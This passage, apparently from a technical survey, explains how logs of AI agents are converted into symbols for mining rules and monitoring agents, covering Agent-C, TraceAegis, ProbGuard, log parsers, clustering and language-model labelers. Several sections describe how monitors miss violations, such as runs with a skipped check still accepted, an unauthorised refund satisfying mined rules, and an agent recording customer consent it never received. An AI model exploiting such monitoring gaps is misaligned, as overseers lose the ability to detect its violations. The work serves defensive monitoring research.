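In the running log, a call and its return are one event, so run 4 has seven events. If calls and returns were separate events, it would have twelve: two customer messages, five calls and five returns. If everything the agent does between two customer messages counted as one event, the run would have four.

Giving tool returns their own symbols mostly adds trivial rules. Cho and colleagues do this by treating every message in a log as an event. In their records of a retail agent, a return always came directly after the look-up `get_order_details`, because the log has that format. Separate return symbols also make the agent look more predictable than it is. A language model given statistics from their automaton predicted the next symbol on this dataset correctly 65.1 per cent of the time, and some of those symbols were returns that had to come next.

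Returns matter when calls take a long time. A rule that a fraud check must finish before a refund starts depends on when the check returns and when the refund is called, so an engineer who joins calls and returns should keep both times. Whole turns are usually too coarse as units. In run 1, the agent looks up the order and asks its question in one turn, so a log of turns can't show which came first.

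A unit can also be a segment of several calls. In process mining, "event abstraction" means grouping low-level events into larger activities. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to detect abnormal agent runs. One of its test agents advises patients which hospital department to visit. The agent extracts keywords from the patient's description, maps them to departments and queries each department's tool for a checklist. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may query orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

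TraceAegis assigns each tool to a level based on where it occurs in normal runs, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits a run that visits two departments into two segments, each containing the shared opening and one department. Without the splitting, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with one language model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another. The rules it learned from unsplit runs mixed up visits to three departments and left out one of the visits.

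The split repeats the shared opening in every segment, which inflates its event count, as slicing by order number does. The levels depend on clean data. Later runs can add relations between tools but can't remove them, so a single corrupted run among the normal ones could permanently make two tools interchangeable.

### Which events to keep

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a raw session as a mixture of actions and the model's thinking, and infers an order for the actions only. That filter is easy to apply when the log labels the thinking. A stricter filter would keep only calls that change something outside the agent. In the running log, this would remove the look-ups and keep messages, refunds and replacements. A miner could then still learn "no REFUND until ASK" but not "no REFUND until LOOKUP", because the LOOKUP events would be gone.

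The stricter filter can also remove the violation itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a test in which a retail agent had to identify the customer before doing anything else. Under an existing guardrail, the agent looked up an order immediately and told the unidentified customer its details. The look-up was a violation even though it changed nothing in the shop's database. Lasting effects are therefore a poor test of a call's relevance if any rule concerns access to information.

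### Calls that run in parallel

An agent can request several calls at once. The log still lists them one after another, perhaps in the order in which they returned. Suppose two calls are independent and either order is equally likely. The probability that they appear in the same order in all n runs is

2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

Each time this happens, the miner finds a precedence rule with confidence 1. A batch of five calls contains ten pairs, so after four runs the expected number of false rules is 1.25. More runs make these coincidences rarer. But if the logging software always writes a batch in the same order, for example alphabetically, each of the ten pairs produces a false rule, no matter how many runs are logged.

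An arbitrary order can also hide a fault. Suppose the refund agent asks the customer "refund $40?" and issues the refund in the same batch. If the log lists the question first, the run satisfies "no REFUND until ASK", even though the customer had no chance to answer.

The remedy is to give all calls in a batch the same position in the trace. Many logs show which calls belong together, because the model requested them in a single message. In other logs, two calls overlap if each started before the other returned. The rule templates then need small changes, because they assume one event per position. If a and b first occur at the same position, both ¬b W a and ¬a W b hold, so the miner would find the false rule in both directions. The response template has the same problem because F includes the current position. G includes it too, so the prohibition template reports a violation even though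 neither event came after the other. The formulas on the right require the two events to occur at different positions.

| Template | One event per position | Batches allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | ¬b W a | ¬b W (a ∧ ¬b) |
| Response | G(a → F b) | G(a → XF b) |
| Prohibition | G(a → G ¬b) | G(a → ¬XF b) |

*AgentLTL* and Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, number the calls in a run consecutively and allow one call per position. Their rules therefore take the order of calls from the log.

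Batches are the easy case because the log shows that the calls had no order. When an agent makes independent calls one at a time, the only way to tell that their order was incidental is to compare runs. Li and colleagues study agents that set up cloud servers. After creating a network, an agent can create a subnet and a security group in either order, but it can't launch the servers until both are ready. Their method, BPOP, treats each successful run as one of the orderings that the same underlying dependencies allow. For every pair of actions, it estimates the probability that one must precede the other.

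The method depends on the runs showing independent actions in both orders. When 80 per cent of the independent pairs appeared in both orders, the recovered dependencies had an F1 score of only 0.41. At 90 per cent, the score was 0.87. A simple counting baseline, which inferred a dependency whenever one action came before another in more than half of the runs, did much worse. Even when every independent pair appeared in both orders, only 22 per cent of the successful runs used to infer its dependencies satisfied them.

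By default, BPOP accepts a dependency if its probability is at least one third. This low threshold suits running the workflow automatically, because a missing dependency can crash the deployment, while an unnecessary one only slows it down. If the mined rules are used to monitor an agent, an unnecessary dependency causes false alarms, so a higher threshold may be better.

### Outcomes

Successful and failed calls usually need different symbols. In the shop example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the agent may call `get_order_details` only after calling `find_user_id_by_email`. The formal rule also requires that the earlier call did not return "Error: user not found" and that the identified customer owns the order. If a failed lookup counted as the earlier call, an agent could satisfy the rule by searching for a customer who doesn't exist.

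The error in this example appears as ordinary text in the tool's output, so an extraction rule that reads only status codes might record the failed search as a success. The engineer therefore has to find out how each tool reports failure. Different types of error should have separate symbols if the agent should respond to them differently, for example by retrying after a timeout but not after permission is denied.

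Whether a failed call should count as a trigger depends on the rule. If the payment system rejects a refund because of a temporary fault and the agent tries again, a rule against refunding an order twice should count only successful refunds. A rule about consent should also count attempts, because an agent that tries to pay without consent has broken the rule even if the payment fails. A successful refund can carry two symbols, one for the attempt and one for the success, while a failed refund carries only the attempt symbol.

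Engineers who want to enforce mined rules face another restriction. Agent-C checks each call before it runs, so its rules can't refer to that call's output. A miner works on finished runs, where every output is available, so it might report "no successful refund until YES". Nobody can check that rule before the refund takes place, but the same rule written for attempted refunds can block the payment in time.

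### Predicates on arguments

Amounts, file paths and addresses have too many possible values to give each value its own symbol. A predicate, a yes-or-no condition on the value, reduces those values to two cases. It might test whether a refund exceeds $100, whether a path lies outside the project folder, or whether a message goes to someone outside the company.

Each predicate added to a tool can double its number of symbols. A tool with three predicates can have 2³ = 8 symbols, one for each combination of true and false. Four such tools can have up to 32 symbols, which gives a template with two blanks up to 32 × 31 = 992 instances. Alternatively, each event can carry the tool's name plus one symbol for every predicate that is true of it. This reduces the total to 16 symbols and 16 × 15 = 240 instances, but a blank filled by a single symbol can't express a combination, such as a large refund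 to a new card.

Written policies often supply the limits. *AgentLTL*, for example, lets users write rules directly over typed calls. A condition can require a particular argument value or test what a tool returned. Users can also program their own predicates, such as one that checks whether an integer is even, and use them in temporal formulas.

An argument predicate can't test a value that isn't an argument. In the running log, `issue_refund` takes only an order number, so a limit on the amount requires data from elsewhere. Agent-C solves this by recording, for each event, the tool, its arguments, its output, and selected values from the tools' stored data as they were just before the call. The tool developers supply read-only functions to get these values, such as one that checks whether a proposed refund would go to the payment method used for the order.

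A predicate may still fail to match the policy. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule checks the original method against stored data, but it accepts a gift card whenever the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". That text doesn't show that the customer has such a card, although the refund tool may check this separately. Similarly, an example in the same paper forbids deleting any path equal to "/root", but "/root/" is a different string that names the same folder. An extraction rule should therefore convert paths to a standard absolute form before comparing them.

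On a customer-service benchmark, agents using Agent-C followed the tool-usage policies in every test. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 77.4 per cent of tests and GPT-5 in 83.7 per cent. The formal guarantee covers the encoded rules, and extends to the written policy only where the predicates express what the policy means.

Where no policy states the permitted values, past runs can suggest them. To learn conditions on arguments, TraceAegis first extracts a rule from each segment of a normal run. If the agent recorded knee pain and suggested an orthopaedic specialist, the rule is "knee pain → orthopaedics". It then groups rules from segments with the same sequence of calls and combines their values. Adding a rule for arm pain gives "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics". When a new run has a sequence of calls seen before, TraceAegis checks whether its values satisfy the condition.

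Observed values don't determine how to treat a new one, such as hip pain. Liu and colleagues use a language model to summarize the rules, and the model may word a condition more broadly than the examples. That helps with new values, but the symbols then no longer follow from fixed rules alone. The same problem arises with numbers, because refunds of $15 and $40 are compatible with a limit of $40, $50 or $1,000.

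The learned conditions improved detection. Without them, F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.948 to 0.892 with one model and from 0.965 to 0.908 with the other. On the same agent, the full TraceAegis system scored between 0.81 and 0.97 with five language models, while the same models scored between 0.67 and 0.87 when they judged runs directly. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with deliberately altered sequences. The paper calls this an accuracy of 94.3 per cent, but the figure is the share of attacks detected and doesn't include false alarms.

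### Shell commands

A shell tool takes its whole command as one string, so the tool's schema contains almost no information about the command. But the string has a grammar, so a parser can split it at operators such as `&&` and then identify each command's program, along with any subcommand, options, files and output redirection. The engineer writes a table that assigns a category to each combination of these parts.

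| Command | Symbol from the first program's name | Symbols after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| `cat notes.txt` | READ | READ |
| `cat notes.txt > config.txt` | READ | WRITE |
| `git status` | GIT | READ |
| `git push` | GIT | PUBLISH |
| `cd build && rm -r cache` | CHANGE_FOLDER | CHANGE_FOLDER, DELETE |
| `python fix.py` | RUN | RUN |

In the second row, the program's name isn't enough to identify the event, because the redirection overwrites a file. In the fifth row, one tool call becomes two events, and the parser must track the current folder to determine which `cache` the second command deletes. Outcomes are also harder to assign, because the shell often returns a single exit code for the whole line, which may not be enough to tell which command caused a failure.

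Parsing can't determine what `fix.py` does, and the script might delete the same folder. Commands that contain variables can be just as hard to interpret. These cases should have their own symbol, because merging them with harmless commands would hide the uncertainty from anyone reading the rules.

Cho and colleagues use a much simpler scheme for SWE-agent, the program that repairs software. They extract commands from code blocks in its messages and group them into search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. They also add two categories for user and assistant messages, and suffixes for message type, which gives 24 symbols, 17 of them rare.

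Even these broad categories separated two ways of failing. In 44 per cent of failed runs, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits, and half of these runs ended with an edit. In the rest, the agent usually stopped much sooner, and 98.7 per cent of these runs reached a wrong submission. But a category such as "execute" covers both running a test and running a script that deletes files, so it is too broad for a rule about deletion.

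### Hand-written rules for twelve datasets

*Automata from Agent Traces*, by the same researchers, tests fixed extraction rules more broadly than the other works discussed here. If a message contains a tool call, the rules use the tool's name. Otherwise, they use an action tag if there is one, then a command in a code block, and failing both, the sender's role and the type of content. The researchers adapted the rules to each dataset by hand.

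| Main source of the symbol | Datasets | Number of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | SWE-smith (software repair) | 9 |
| Tool name | tau2-bench airline, retail and telecom (customer service) | 17, 18 and 42 |
| Type of action on a web page | Mind2Web and WebArena | 7 and 24 |
| Type of action on a phone | GUI-Odyssey | 6 |
| Mouse or keyboard command | AgentNet (desktop work) | 24 |
| Category of shell command | SWE-agent (software repair) | 24 |
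| Agent's role and type of action | Who_and_When (several cooperating agents) | 8 |

Two further datasets, ATBench on safety and OSWorld on desktop work, have 14 and 26 symbols.

Cho and colleagues attribute the small alphabets to the limited set of tools and actions available to agents. The extraction rules also contribute, because they discard most details of each action. A Mind2Web record describes the page element that the agent clicked, but the symbol is only CLICK. Clicking "Buy now" and clicking "Cancel" therefore produce the same symbol, so no rule over this alphabet can refer specifically to purchases.

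The paper's comparison of coarser and finer alphabets, described in the previous section, is little help in choosing one. Finer alphabets did better only at predicting failure, and clearly so on just four datasets. Even that result is weaker than it looks, because three of the paper's four levels of detail produced the same alphabet on the two datasets with detailed results. On SWE-agent, an alphabet of two symbols predicted failure slightly better than one of 18 (AUROC 0.663 against 0.659). The wider comparison is reported for "all twelve labeled datasets", but according to the paper's description of the data, only nine have usable outcome labels. Who_and_When, for example, contains only failed runs, so it has no successes to compare them with.

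GUI-Odyssey is one of the four datasets on which the finer alphabet helped. Its six symbols include COMPLETE and INCOMPLETE, which mark the outcome of the run, so a predictor needs only the last symbol. The researchers therefore exclude this dataset from their main results. The remaining evidence that tool names improve prediction comes from three parts of one customer-service benchmark. None of the tested levels included argument predicates or the outcomes of individual calls.

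The researchers also tested the automata on altered runs. The automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled runs, but between 61 and 98 per cent of runs with a single symbol deleted, depending on the dataset. A skipped check would appear as a missing symbol of this kind. The automata often accept such a run because they compare only neighbouring symbols, and the symbols on either side of the gap may also be neighbours in other runs.

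Symbols based on tool names seem to carry over from one language model to another. In the customer-service data, four models used the same tools. On average, an automaton built from one model's runs could follow 96.2 per cent of another model's run in the airline part, 97.2 per cent in retail and 99.0 per cent in telecom. An operator who replaces the model but keeps the tools can probably keep the extraction rules too, although even very coarse alphabets score highly on this measure.

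The same paper applies ProbGuard, a method designed for detailed predicates, to data that has only action names. ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues published in 2025, is a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will soon reach an unsafe state. In household tasks, its states use hand-written predicates such as "there is a fork in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". No such predicates existed for five of the datasets above, so Cho and colleagues used their own action symbols as the states and marked a state as unsafe if it was more typical of failed runs than of successful ones.

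ProbGuard then achieved an average AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.817 for the researchers' own method. They tried 20 configurations of ProbGuard on each dataset and reported the best, which favours ProbGuard. But they ran the comparison themselves, and their method's features included message lengths, error rates and timings, which they did not give to ProbGuard. The results show that ProbGuard performs modestly on these data without its predicates, but not how much suitable predicates would have helped, because nobody wrote them.

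Cho and colleagues acknowledge that each dataset needs someone who knows the domain, and they leave automatic discovery of the extraction rules to future work. They also limit their claims to agents with structured tool calls.

### Consent in the running log

The refund agent makes structured tool calls, and fixed rules find some real regularities in its log. With tool names as symbols, 9 of the 20 possible precedence rules have confidence 1. Four of these are trivial because they only require an earlier customer message. The other five require the agent to look up an order before writing to the customer, and to do both before paying a refund or sending a replacement. The only rule that connects a refund to anything the customer wrote is the trivial "no issue_refund until user_message".

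The order numbers in the calls support a stricter rule, that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. All four refunds satisfy this rule, including the unauthorised refund of order 41, because the agent had looked up that order. Adding symbols for success and failure doesn't distinguish the unauthorised refund either. Run 4 would produce the same symbols if the customer had agreed to both refunds, because the difference is in the text of the question.

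Simple text patterns are a possible extension, but they can extract the wrong value. To check whether an agent's answer rests on evidence, *AgentLTL* uses fixed patterns to extract identifiers, file paths and numbers from the answer, then looks for them in the tools' outputs. This works if the important words have a predictable form. In run 1, a pattern for numbers applied to the question "refund $40?" returns 40, the amount rather than the order number.

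Searching the customer's answers for the word "yes" is no more reliable. It finds the consent in runs 1 and 4 but misses "go ahead" in run 3. If only messages containing "yes" count as YES, the rule "no REFUND until YES" holds for three of the four refunds, including the unauthorised one in run 4, but fails for the legitimate refund in run 3.

A shop could avoid the problem in future logs by changing the tools. A consent tool might show the customer the order number and the amount with two buttons, and return the choice as a typed value. Fixed rules could then link each refund to a specific consent. For its tests, Agent-C added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which, judging by its name, records a confirmation as a call. But if the agent makes such a call, the log contains only the agent's claim that the customer agreed. An agent that misunderstood the answer in run 4 could record consent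 for both orders and satisfy the rule.

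## Symbols from clustering similar events

Fixed rules could not identify which customers had agreed to a refund, and adding more rules would mean anticipating every way to say yes. An engineer can instead have an algorithm group similar events and use each group as a symbol. The algorithm can group program output by whether the same words appear in the same places. For text written by people or language models, it usually converts each event into a list of numbers and groups events whose numbers are close.

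### Templates in machine-written text

Much of the free text in an agent's log comes from ordinary programs. The shop's order system might print `Error: order 17 not found` and later `Error: order 52 not found`. Both lines follow the template `Error: order <*> not found`, where `<*>` stands for any value. A log parser recovers such templates from the lines. The template becomes the symbol, and the values remain available as arguments.

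*SCOPE* (2026) counts Drain, a parser from 2017, among the most effective that use no language model. Drain handles one line at a time:

1. It splits the line into words and goes to the branch of a tree that holds lines with the same number of words.
2. It follows the line's first few words down the tree to a fixed depth. Words that contain digits count as variables and share a branch.
3. At the end of the branch it finds a short list of templates. It compares the line with each one and computes the share of positions that have the same word.
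4. If the best share reaches a threshold, the line joins that template, and any words that differ become `<*>`. Otherwise the line starts a new template.

The procedure is fast and gives identical lines the same template, but it does not take meaning into account. In *DeepParse*, Shetaia and Kauffman (2026) ran Drain with a threshold of 0.4. "Payment was accepted" and "Payment was declined" share two of their three words, so at that setting they would merge into `Payment was <*>`, giving success and failure the same symbol. Some newer parsers guard against this. One that Beck et al. (2025) review in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* revises a template when its variable parts contain words linked to failures. Drain also makes the opposite error, often splitting one kind of event into two by treating "user admin" as fixed text and "user 1001" as text with a variable.

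Researchers score parsers by grouping accuracy, the share of lines put in exactly the right group, and parsing accuracy, the share whose template is right word for word. Beck et al. compared parsers on 16 standard datasets and on a set of audit logs that they labelled themselves to test the parsers on unfamiliar text. The averages below include the audit logs.

| Parser | Uses | Grouping, average | Parsing, average | Grouping, audit logs |
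|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | word positions | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Brain | word positions | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| LogBatcher | GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| LILAC | GPT-3.5 and examples of four templates | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Drain and Brain did badly on the audit logs even though the researchers had tuned the parsers' settings on them. LILAC got a perfect score, but the audit logs contain only eight templates and it had been given labelled examples of four. The output of an agent's tools is probably more like the audit logs than like the standard datasets, on which developers have been testing parsers for years. Labelling a few lines of each tool's output by hand seems worthwhile.

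The relevant score depends on the rule. Beck et al. note that a tool which reads only template identifiers needs correct groups but can ignore errors in the template's wording. The same holds for a miner that reads only symbols. A rule that applies to each order separately also needs the order number, and Drain's low parsing accuracy suggests that Drain would often extract the wrong text. Both scores also count lines, so frequent messages dominate them. If 990 of 1,000 lines report success and the parser misplaces only the ten error lines, grouping accuracy is 0.99, but no rule about those errors is reliable. *TRAIL* (2026) scores parsers separately on frequent and rare groups, which is a useful precedent.

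Shetaia and Kauffman keep Drain but replace its digit heuristic. A language model reads 50 varied sample lines and writes search patterns for the variable parts, which Drain then applies to the whole log. With the model trained on labelled samples from each system, average parsing accuracy across 16 datasets rose from 0.34 to 0.98 and grouping accuracy from 0.86 to 0.94, although grouping accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on one dataset. When they applied the method to an industrial partner's login records, an anomaly detector's false alarms fell from 147 to 96 a day.

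Templates don't work well for conversation. The agent's questions "refund $40?" and "refund $15?" share a template, but the consents "yes please", "go ahead" and "yes" get three different ones, because no two of them have the same length and share a word in the same position. Some tools also shorten the sequences of templates. *LogCopilot* (2026) collapses immediate repetitions, which makes a workflow easier to read. In run 4, it would merge the two refunds into one, and the unauthorised refund would disappear.

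### Vectors, Ward linkage and the silhouette score

The second procedure turns each event into a vector, a list of numbers. An engineer can define the numbers by hand, for example 1 if the call is a retry and 0 if it isn't. Alternatively, a sentence encoder produces hundreds or thousands of numbers from the text. This is a neural network trained to give similar texts similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby vectors.

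Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers for each customer reply. The first depends mostly on the reply's subject, and the second on whether the customer agrees. The values in this example are invented.

| Reply | Subject | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "yes, refund it" | 4 | 1 |
| "no, don't refund it" | 4 | 0 |
| "go ahead" | 0 | 1 |
| "no thanks" | 0 | 0 |

Ward linkage starts with every event in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. It always chooses the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between events and the centres of their clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B events and a distance d between their centres, a merge adds

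n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B) · d².

Merging "yes, refund it" with "no, don't refund it" adds ½ · 1² = 0.5, while merging it with "go ahead" adds ½ · 4² = 8. Ward linkage therefore pairs the two replies that mention refunds, and then the two that don't, which also adds 0.5. Joining the two pairs would add another 16.

The engineer still has to decide where to stop merging, and the silhouette score is a common criterion. For each event, let a be its average distance to the other events in its cluster, and b its average distance to the events in the nearest other cluster. The event's score is

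s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 if the event lies well inside its own cluster and negative if it lies closer to another one. An event alone in its cluster scores 0. For "yes, refund it" in the first grouping below, a is 1 and b is about 4.06, so s is 0.75.

| Grouping | Average silhouette |
|---|---|
| Two clusters: mentions refunds, doesn't mention refunds | 0.75 |
| Three clusters: mentions refunds, "go ahead", "no thanks" | 0.38 |
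| Two clusters: yes, no | −0.36 |

The grouping by subject scores higher, but it is useless for a rule about consent. If the refund-related cluster were the witness, a refund after "no, don't refund it" would satisfy the rule and a refund after "go ahead" would break it. The grouping that the rule needs has a negative score. A high silhouette therefore only indicates that the clusters are compact and far apart in the chosen numbers.

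The scale of each feature also affects the clusters. If the agreement column ran from 0 to 8 instead of from 0 to 1, Ward linkage would group the replies by yes and no, and the silhouette would favour that grouping. Someone who picks features by hand can therefore scale up the ones that capture the distinctions a rule needs. With a sentence encoder, nobody knows in advance which combination of output dimensions to scale up.

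### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) builds on this procedure. Its tool, TraceToChain, estimates how likely an agent is to complete its task within a given number of steps. It represents each step as a vector, using either rule-based features, such as tool type, a retry flag and an error code, or a sentence encoder applied to the agent's written reasoning. It clusters the vectors with Ward linkage, tries every number of clusters in a chosen range and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score.

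Each cluster becomes a state of a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Two further states, success and failure, end a run. Let c_ij be the number of times state j directly followed state i, c_i the number of times a run left state i in any direction, and m the number of clusters. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2).

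The added 1 gives moves that are absent from the log a nonzero probability. With hundreds of runs, it barely changes the estimates for common moves, but in the running log it would change them a lot. REFUND follows YES all three times, yet with seven symbols the estimate is only 4/12, or 0.33. The confidence of a mined rule should therefore be computed from the raw counts.

TraceToChain then tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. It compares the chain with a second-order version, in which the next state depends on the last two, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). This criterion rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each free parameter. The difference between the two models is

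ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models assign to the log, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. The tool keeps the simpler chain if the difference is positive. With five clusters, the simpler chain has 30 free probabilities and the other has 150, so the extra memory has to raise the log-probability by more than 120. Given enough runs, this test should detect when a second look-up hides the customer's answer, as in the earlier example.

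The other check, on timing, compares the share of successful runs that had finished by each step with the share the chain predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two shares and rejects the chain if a gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p ≤ 0.05). TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both checks. On artificial data, the timing check alone was not enough. It rejected none of the chains for 15 sets of runs generated with second-order memory, whereas the AIC test rejected all of them. For 30 sets generated without such memory, every chain passed both checks.

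For the main test, the researchers generated 400 artificial runs for each of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct and AutoGPT. For each framework, they fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the reliability curve of the other half, which is the probability of success within d steps for each d up to 50. The largest error on any curve was 0.053, and the median of the seven curves' largest errors was 0.048. All seven chains passed the timing check, with a lowest p-value of 0.78.

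These results don't show that clustering works on free text. Each artificial step had a type, and its vector contained a 1 for that type and 0 for the others, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. With six types, two steps of the same type would typically be about 0.3 apart and two steps of different types about 1.4, so almost any clustering algorithm would separate them. The runs also came from a Markov chain, the kind of model that the tool fits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this. It offers the sentence encoder as an interchangeable option, and leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (software repair) and τ-bench (customer service) for later because they lack the per-step features it needs.

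Even on real data, both checks could accept an alphabet that is unsuitable for a rule. If clustering merged YES and NO into REPLY, for example, no rule could distinguish consent from refusal. In the running log, every answer directly follows the agent's question, so knowing the step before the answer doesn't help predict what comes next, and the AIC test would not detect the merge.

### Clusters of real agent steps

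Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, clustered steps from real runs on three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They encoded each action and the response to it as text vectors, joined the two vectors, and clustered the results with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, leaves isolated points unassigned and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the cluster labels whether a run would succeed.

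Given only how often a run visited each cluster, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.92 across the nine combinations of benchmark and language model, so the clusters clearly retained information about success. Adding pairs of consecutive clusters raised the AUROC by more than 0.01 in only one of the nine cases. Most of the usable information was therefore in which clusters a run visited, whereas specification mining depends on their order. The experiment tested only how well the clusters predict success, so it is unknown whether any of them corresponds to an act such as asking for consent.

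The method also builds separate clusters for each task, from up to 50 runs of that task, which suits its purpose of comparing attempts at the same problem. But cluster 3 in one task is unrelated to cluster 3 in another, so a rule mined from one customer's complaint could not be checked on another customer's without first matching the clusters.

Rare events are another difficulty. Gill and colleagues required at least five steps per cluster and put all unassigned steps into one outlier state. The single refusal in the running log would share that state with any other unusual steps, so a rule such as "no REFUND after OUTLIER" would have no clear meaning. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups an agent's answers about access to a resource with k-means, which divides vectors among a fixed number of centres. It reports one cluster of 58 answers, one of 37 and three with a single answer each,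 which it dismisses as negligible. Ignoring single answers is reasonable for an overview, but in a search for violations a lone event may be the most interesting one in the log.

Clusters can also reflect a step's position in the run. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) clusters the reasoning steps of language models into seven groups. It computes each step's vector from a sum over all the text up to and including that step. The numbers in the vector measure the size of this sum, so they can only grow as the run goes on, and some clusters may just group early steps or late steps. A miner would then find high-confidence precedence rules that reflect step position rather than what the model did. A table of clusters against step numbers would reveal this problem.

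### Topic instead of act

The invented replies exaggerate a real weakness of text encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that similarity between embeddings, the vectors an encoder produces, mainly reflects topic and largely misses negation, such as the "not" that separates "The horse is white" from "The horse is not white". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also reports high similarity between sentences that differ only in a negation.

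*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in encoders that match text with images, adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector by 31 per cent of the vector's length. If both vectors have the same length, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A clustering algorithm would probably put a phrase and its negation together unless most other phrases in the log were even more alike. The direction of the shift was fairly consistent across phrases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between shifts. The vectors therefore contain information about negation, but negation has little effect on the overall distance between them.

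None of these works tested replies to an agent, and encoders differ, so an engineer should test the one in use. A quick test is to write a few dozen replies in threes, such as "yes, refund it", "no, don't refund it" and "go ahead", and count how often the encoder places the first closer to the second than to the third. If this happens often, a classifier trained on labelled replies may still separate consent from refusal, because training can find the direction in which negation moves the vectors. The engineer could also change the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* fine-tuned one on synthetic examples and reports significantly better results on negation tests. Both remedies require someone to decide beforehand that consent matters, which removes much of the appeal of clustering.

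### Clusters that change and clusters without names

Clusters depend on everything in the log, so new events can change the symbols of old ones. Suppose two complaints about a late delivery, with vectors (20, 1) and (20, 0), are added to the four invented replies. The natural division into three pairs has an average silhouette of 0.82, but putting all four replies in one cluster and the complaints in another gives 0.87, so choosing the highest silhouette now produces two clusters. "Yes, refund it" and "no thanks" then get the same symbol because of messages unrelated to refunds. Any rule that used the old clusters would have to be mined again.

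An engineer can measure this instability by clustering several random samples of the runs and counting how often two events that share a cluster in one sample are separated in another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* resamples runs to put uncertainty ranges on its probabilities, but by default it keeps the original clusters and assigns each step to the nearest centre. Reclustering the steps for each sample widens the ranges, so the published ranges leave out some of the uncertainty that comes from the clustering.

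For monitoring, it makes sense to freeze the clusters after mining and assign each later event to the nearest centre. Old events then keep their symbols, but a new kind of event gets an old symbol, however poorly it fits. To catch such events, the monitor can send any event that is too far from its nearest centre to a person instead.

Mining clusters produces rules like "no cluster 7 until cluster 3", which nobody can assess until the clusters have names. *Semantic Feature Analysis* has a language model name each cluster from a sample of three runs, which is small enough to miss a minority of different events. If a tenth of a large cluster is refusals and the rest is consents, a random sample of three contains no refusal 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), in which case the model will probably name the cluster "consent". Also reading the events farthest from the cluster's centre gives a better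 chance of finding those that don't fit.

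## Symbols assigned by a language model

A language model can recognize "go ahead" as consent when it follows the question "refund $40?", which text patterns and clusters of vectors did not do reliably. Engineers can have a model discover an alphabet by reading a log and proposing symbols. They can also use it as a labeler, which applies an existing alphabet by reading each event and picking a symbol from a fixed list. A mistake in discovery can remove a distinction from every run, but the list of symbols is short enough for a person to review. A mistake in application affects single events, and someone has to compare symbols with events to find it.

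### Discovering an alphabet

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had no list of the things that their penetration-testing agent does, so they let a language model propose one. Their system, ATLAS, treats each command and its output as one event and proceeds in three steps:

1. The model receives batches of events from all runs and proposes a category for each command and each output.
2. Different batches produce different names for the same thing. The model therefore receives the full list of categories and merges those with similar meanings.
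3. The model receives one complete run and the merged list, and assigns a command category and an output category to each event. If its answer has the wrong format, the program asks again with a prompt that corrects the format.

A command's category names what the agent did and sometimes, in parentheses, what it acted on. An output's category always has two parts, the output's value to the agent and the part of the system it concerns, as in `EXPLOITABLE_FILE` or `ERROR_NONE`. For the refund agent, the same scheme might label a look-up as `LOOKUP(order)` with the output `FOUND_ORDER` or `ERROR_ORDER`. An engineer who finds the alphabet too fine can easily coarsen it by dropping the second part of each label and mining again. However, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten commands, five values and six targets allow 300, although most may never occur.

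The researchers recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run. ATLAS also stores a map from each command category back to the concrete commands that it most often replaced. The map helps in reviewing an alphabet because it shows what each symbol covers in practice. For example, if REFUND and REPLACE events both appeared under RESOLVE_COMPLAINT, the merging step would have removed a distinction that the consent rule needs. Such losses are likely unless the prompt mentions the rules an engineer cares about, because the step merges only by similarity of meaning. The map omits rare commands, so it can miss mislabelled events, which are often rare.

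Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the labels and don't compare alternative alphabets. Their evidence that the symbols are useful is indirect. A smaller language model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with live suggestions from the learned models, and in 1 of 60 without help. The suggestions included concrete commands, and the system also detected repetitions and dead ends, so the labels account for only part of the improvement.

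### Applying a fixed alphabet

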